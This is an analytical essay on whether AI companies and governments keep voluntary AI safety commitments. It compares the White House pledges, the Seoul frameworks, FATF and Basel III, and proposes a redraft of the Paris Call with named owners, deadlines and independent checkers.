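In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary pledges from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The pledges covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. They set no deadlines for specific results, and no one was responsible for monitoring them.

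*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledges, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

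A named body can produce endorsement without much implementation. In the answers on information sharing, all 16 companies got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven got credit for belonging to a forum where companies share information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through separate agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

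The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where 11 companies got zero. The average was 17% according to the paper's abstract but 22.9% according to its results section, and the lower figure fits the individual scores better. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to disclose, so these scores measure disclosure as well as conduct.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% for compliance with their pledges, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. They think the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, some of the apparent compliance comes from companies pledging to do what they were already doing.

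The study can't measure the effect of a deadline, because none of the pledges had one that could be compared with the rest. The 53% average isn't fairly comparable with the 12 of 20 Seoul signatories that published frameworks, because publishing one document is much easier than satisfying 30 separate tests. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a pledge, partly so that the public can see what has changed.

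### Money laundering and bank capital

Supporters of enforceable AI standards often point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, and the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards. In both cases, most of the compliance checking came after the standard was set.

The G7 leaders set up the FATF in July 1989 and made it responsible for reporting by April 1990. It issued 40 recommendations that month. Member countries then began to evaluate one another, and evaluators now assess separately whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Tom Wheeler's Brookings commentary describes the result as a blacklist in the financial markets, so the formally voluntary recommendations are effectively mandatory.

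The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, has no legal power over any bank, but national regulators turn its standards into binding rules, and members review one another's rules. Even so, the committee postponed the start of the last part of its Basel III standards from January 2022 to January 2023 because of the pandemic, and the EU, Britain and the United States all missed the new date.

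G20 promises on financial regulation have an average compliance of 76%, among the highest of any subject, according to the G20 Research Group. The Global Solutions Initiative reports 100% compliance with the only one of these promises that named the G20's finance ministers, but one promise is weak evidence.

AI governance lacks the enforcement powers and the effective threat of a blacklist that made these arrangements work. Bank supervisors already had legal powers at home, whereas the British and American AI institutes can't make a developer hand over a model. A blacklist hurts most countries because their banks need to deal with foreign ones, but a country that builds no frontier models would have little to fear from a list of unsafe developers. The United States could also threaten to withhold models from any country that listed an American company.

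### The cases side by side

The table below classifies the texts and bodies by what each had specified and the level of adoption it had reached in early December 2026. "Owner" means whoever has to deliver the product.

| Case | Date | Named owner | Defined product | Named checker | Adoption reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | No | Each company | Mostly vague | No | Partial implementation |
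| Seoul companies' frameworks | Yes | Each company | Yes | No | Implementation by 12 of 20 |
| Seoul ministers' thresholds | Yes, as an ambition | No | Loosely | No | Endorsement |
| G7 reporting framework | Yes, for the first round | Each organisation, with the OECD | Yes | No | Implementation by 44 organisations |
| Companies' planned standards authority (SAFA) | Tentative | Three companies | Partly | No | Not launched |
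| Network's guidance on automated tests | Yes | UK institute | Yes | No | Published, use unknown |
| Network's guidance on agents | No | No | Loosely | No | Not published |
| Scientists' safety cases | No | Developers | Partly | National authorities | Proposal |
| China's WAICO | None for testing | None for testing | None for testing | No | Endorsement of the treaty |
| China's evaluation initiative (CAICT) | No | CAICT | Loosely | No | Launched |
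| US-China exchange on testing | No | No | Loosely | No | Announced |
| Costa Rica's list at the UN | Yes | No | Loosely | No | Proposal |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | No | No | Loosely | No | Endorsement |
| Paris Call's common framework | No | No | Loosely | No | Endorsement |
| EU law and code | Yes | Each developer | Yes | EU's AI Office | Implementation, compliance not publicly verified |
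| US testing framework, August 2026 | Yes | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Yes | No | Complete, according to the White House |
| White House accord | Yes | Each company | Mostly | Auditors, not all yet hired | Endorsement, with dates still ahead |
| FATF | Yes | The task force, then each country | Yes | Other members | Verified compliance in some countries |
| Basel III | Yes, often missed | National regulators | Yes | Other members | Implementation, partly verified |

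Wherever a text set a deadline that has now passed, and specified who was responsible and what they had to produce, at least some of those responsible delivered or said they had. Much less followed when a text set only a deadline. The Seoul summit offers the closest comparison, because companies and ministers set themselves the same deadline in the same week. Each company had to write its own document, and most published one. No one was assigned responsibility for the ministers' thresholds, and no common proposal appeared.

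This comparison is suggestive, but the ministers also had a harder task and might have failed even with a named drafter. Three companies had published detailed policies before Seoul, and a company can approve a document without asking its competitors. The ministers needed 27 countries and the EU to agree on how much risk was too much, and the American administration changed three weeks before the deadline.

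Counting cases can prove little about whether deadlines and named responsibilities matter. Suppose there were eight comparable cases, four with a deadline and a named owner and four without, and that the first four all succeeded and the others all failed. If deadlines and owners had no effect, a split that clean would occur by chance once in 70 times. But if one of the first four had failed and one of the others had succeeded, chance would produce a result at least that favourable 17 times in 70, or about 24%. Whether SAFA or the secret American framework counts as a success could therefore determine whether the pattern looks like more than chance.

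The cases aren't independent either. The same companies appear in many of them, and the Paris Call was written by people who knew what had happened after Seoul. Several undated promises are only weeks or months old, so it is too early to conclude much from their lack of results.

A deadline also lets outsiders tell when a signatory is late. They can identify the Seoul signatories that had published nothing by February 2025, but they can't show that the Paris Call's signatories are late, because it set no deadline. A list of known failures will therefore contain mostly promises with deadlines, even if promises without deadlines fail more often.

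Some frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached, but the possibility of a fine may explain part of that change. The G7's first reporting round had no penalty, so it is better evidence of the effect of deadlines alone. It shows that a deadline can affect when organisations file, but not that it affects whether they file.

### What precise texts cost

A company with a deadline may publish a framework before it is ready, as xAI did with its draft for the Paris summit. Haste might also explain some of the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the published frameworks. More time might not have helped, though, since the companies that missed the deadline had still published nothing ten months later.

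Drafters can also commit to a test too early. If the signatories of the Paris Call had met in early 2026 and written the British institute's simulated network attack into the text, a model would have completed it by April. The EU's computing threshold has become outdated in a similar way. States can also use a precise text to limit the body that applies it. When states negotiated the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime to avoid giving the court broad authority, as Abbott and colleagues recount. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes more generally that high precision may indicate low delegation. This suggests that an agreement on testing should specify who must publish what and when, but leave the choice of tests to a technical body.

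The biggest drawback of deadlines and named responsibilities may be that fewer states and firms sign. Abbott and colleagues argue that vagueness is usually a deliberate choice, not bad drafting. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, add that states and firms often prefer, for good reasons, agreements with less precision, weaker obligations or less delegation. Meta refused to sign the EU code but signed the White House accord, which had no dates for its first two months. If the accord had contained the EU's reporting deadlines from the start, Meta might have refused to sign it too.

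Introducing duties in stages reduces some of these drawbacks. In 1985, countries agreed to protect the ozone layer through a binding but vague convention. They added the much more precise Montreal Protocol in 1987, and later a procedure for dealing with countries that failed to comply. The EU similarly set enforcement of its duties for new general-purpose models to start a year after the duties themselves. States can join before they know every detail, but they need a fixed date for the next stage, because without one they may never produce more than the vague text.

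If a framework sets review dates, a technical body could replace outdated tests every six months without changing the duty to report. An exit clause may also help keep nervous signatories in the agreement. Most arms control treaties allow a party to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A milder version for AI companies would let them miss a deadline if they first published the reason, although a company could abuse this if nobody were responsible for judging the reason.

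### The Paris Call's first commitment, redrafted

The first commitment in the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs binds "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establish a common framework, "building on existing frameworks". The following version, written here as an illustration, keeps that aim but adds an owner, dates, a product and a checker:

> The British and French national AI institutes will publish a draft common framework for evaluating frontier models by 1 June 2027 and the final version by 9 November 2027. The draft will define which models it covers and contain one form for reporting tests of cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks and of loss of control, including the conditions of each test. Once the final version is published, each developer that has signed will publish a completed form within 30 days of releasing a covered model,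 listing any result it withholds and the reason. Canada and Japan will choose three evaluators with no financial ties to a developer. The evaluators will check the forms against the developers' records and publish a list of complete, incomplete and missing forms every six months. The institutes will review the recommended tests every six months and the whole framework by November 2028.

The first date falls three weeks before the Geneva summit, where governments could discuss the draft. The second is exactly a year after the Paris meeting, which fits the modest evidence for short deadlines. Britain could also use the document during its G20 presidency that year. The two institutes could start from the Network's guidance and the EU's Model Reports, and could finish without every other signatory's approval.

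The redraft would give most of the work to a few signatories. Signatories that build no frontier models, such as Synthesia and Sierra Leone, could sign without having to file anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft would have to file regularly and open their records to the checkers. They already publish much about their models, so they might accept the form but object to the checkers, especially when a test result came from a classified American review. The White House has already asked developers to delay Britain's access to new models, and could ask them to stay out of this arrangement too.

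Mistral and Cohere might object to the cost, which is harder for smaller developers to afford. Mistral has already missed one such deadline. France, Finland and the Netherlands might worry about duplicating the EU's reporting system. Britain might hesitate to lead a project in which its institute couldn't compel anyone to cooperate.

The drafters could probably win back some of these signatories by removing the evaluators' access to company records. The evaluators could still count missing forms, but they would have to rely on the developers' own account of the results. Removing the deadlines would win back more signatories and leave a text much like the one governments and companies signed in Paris.
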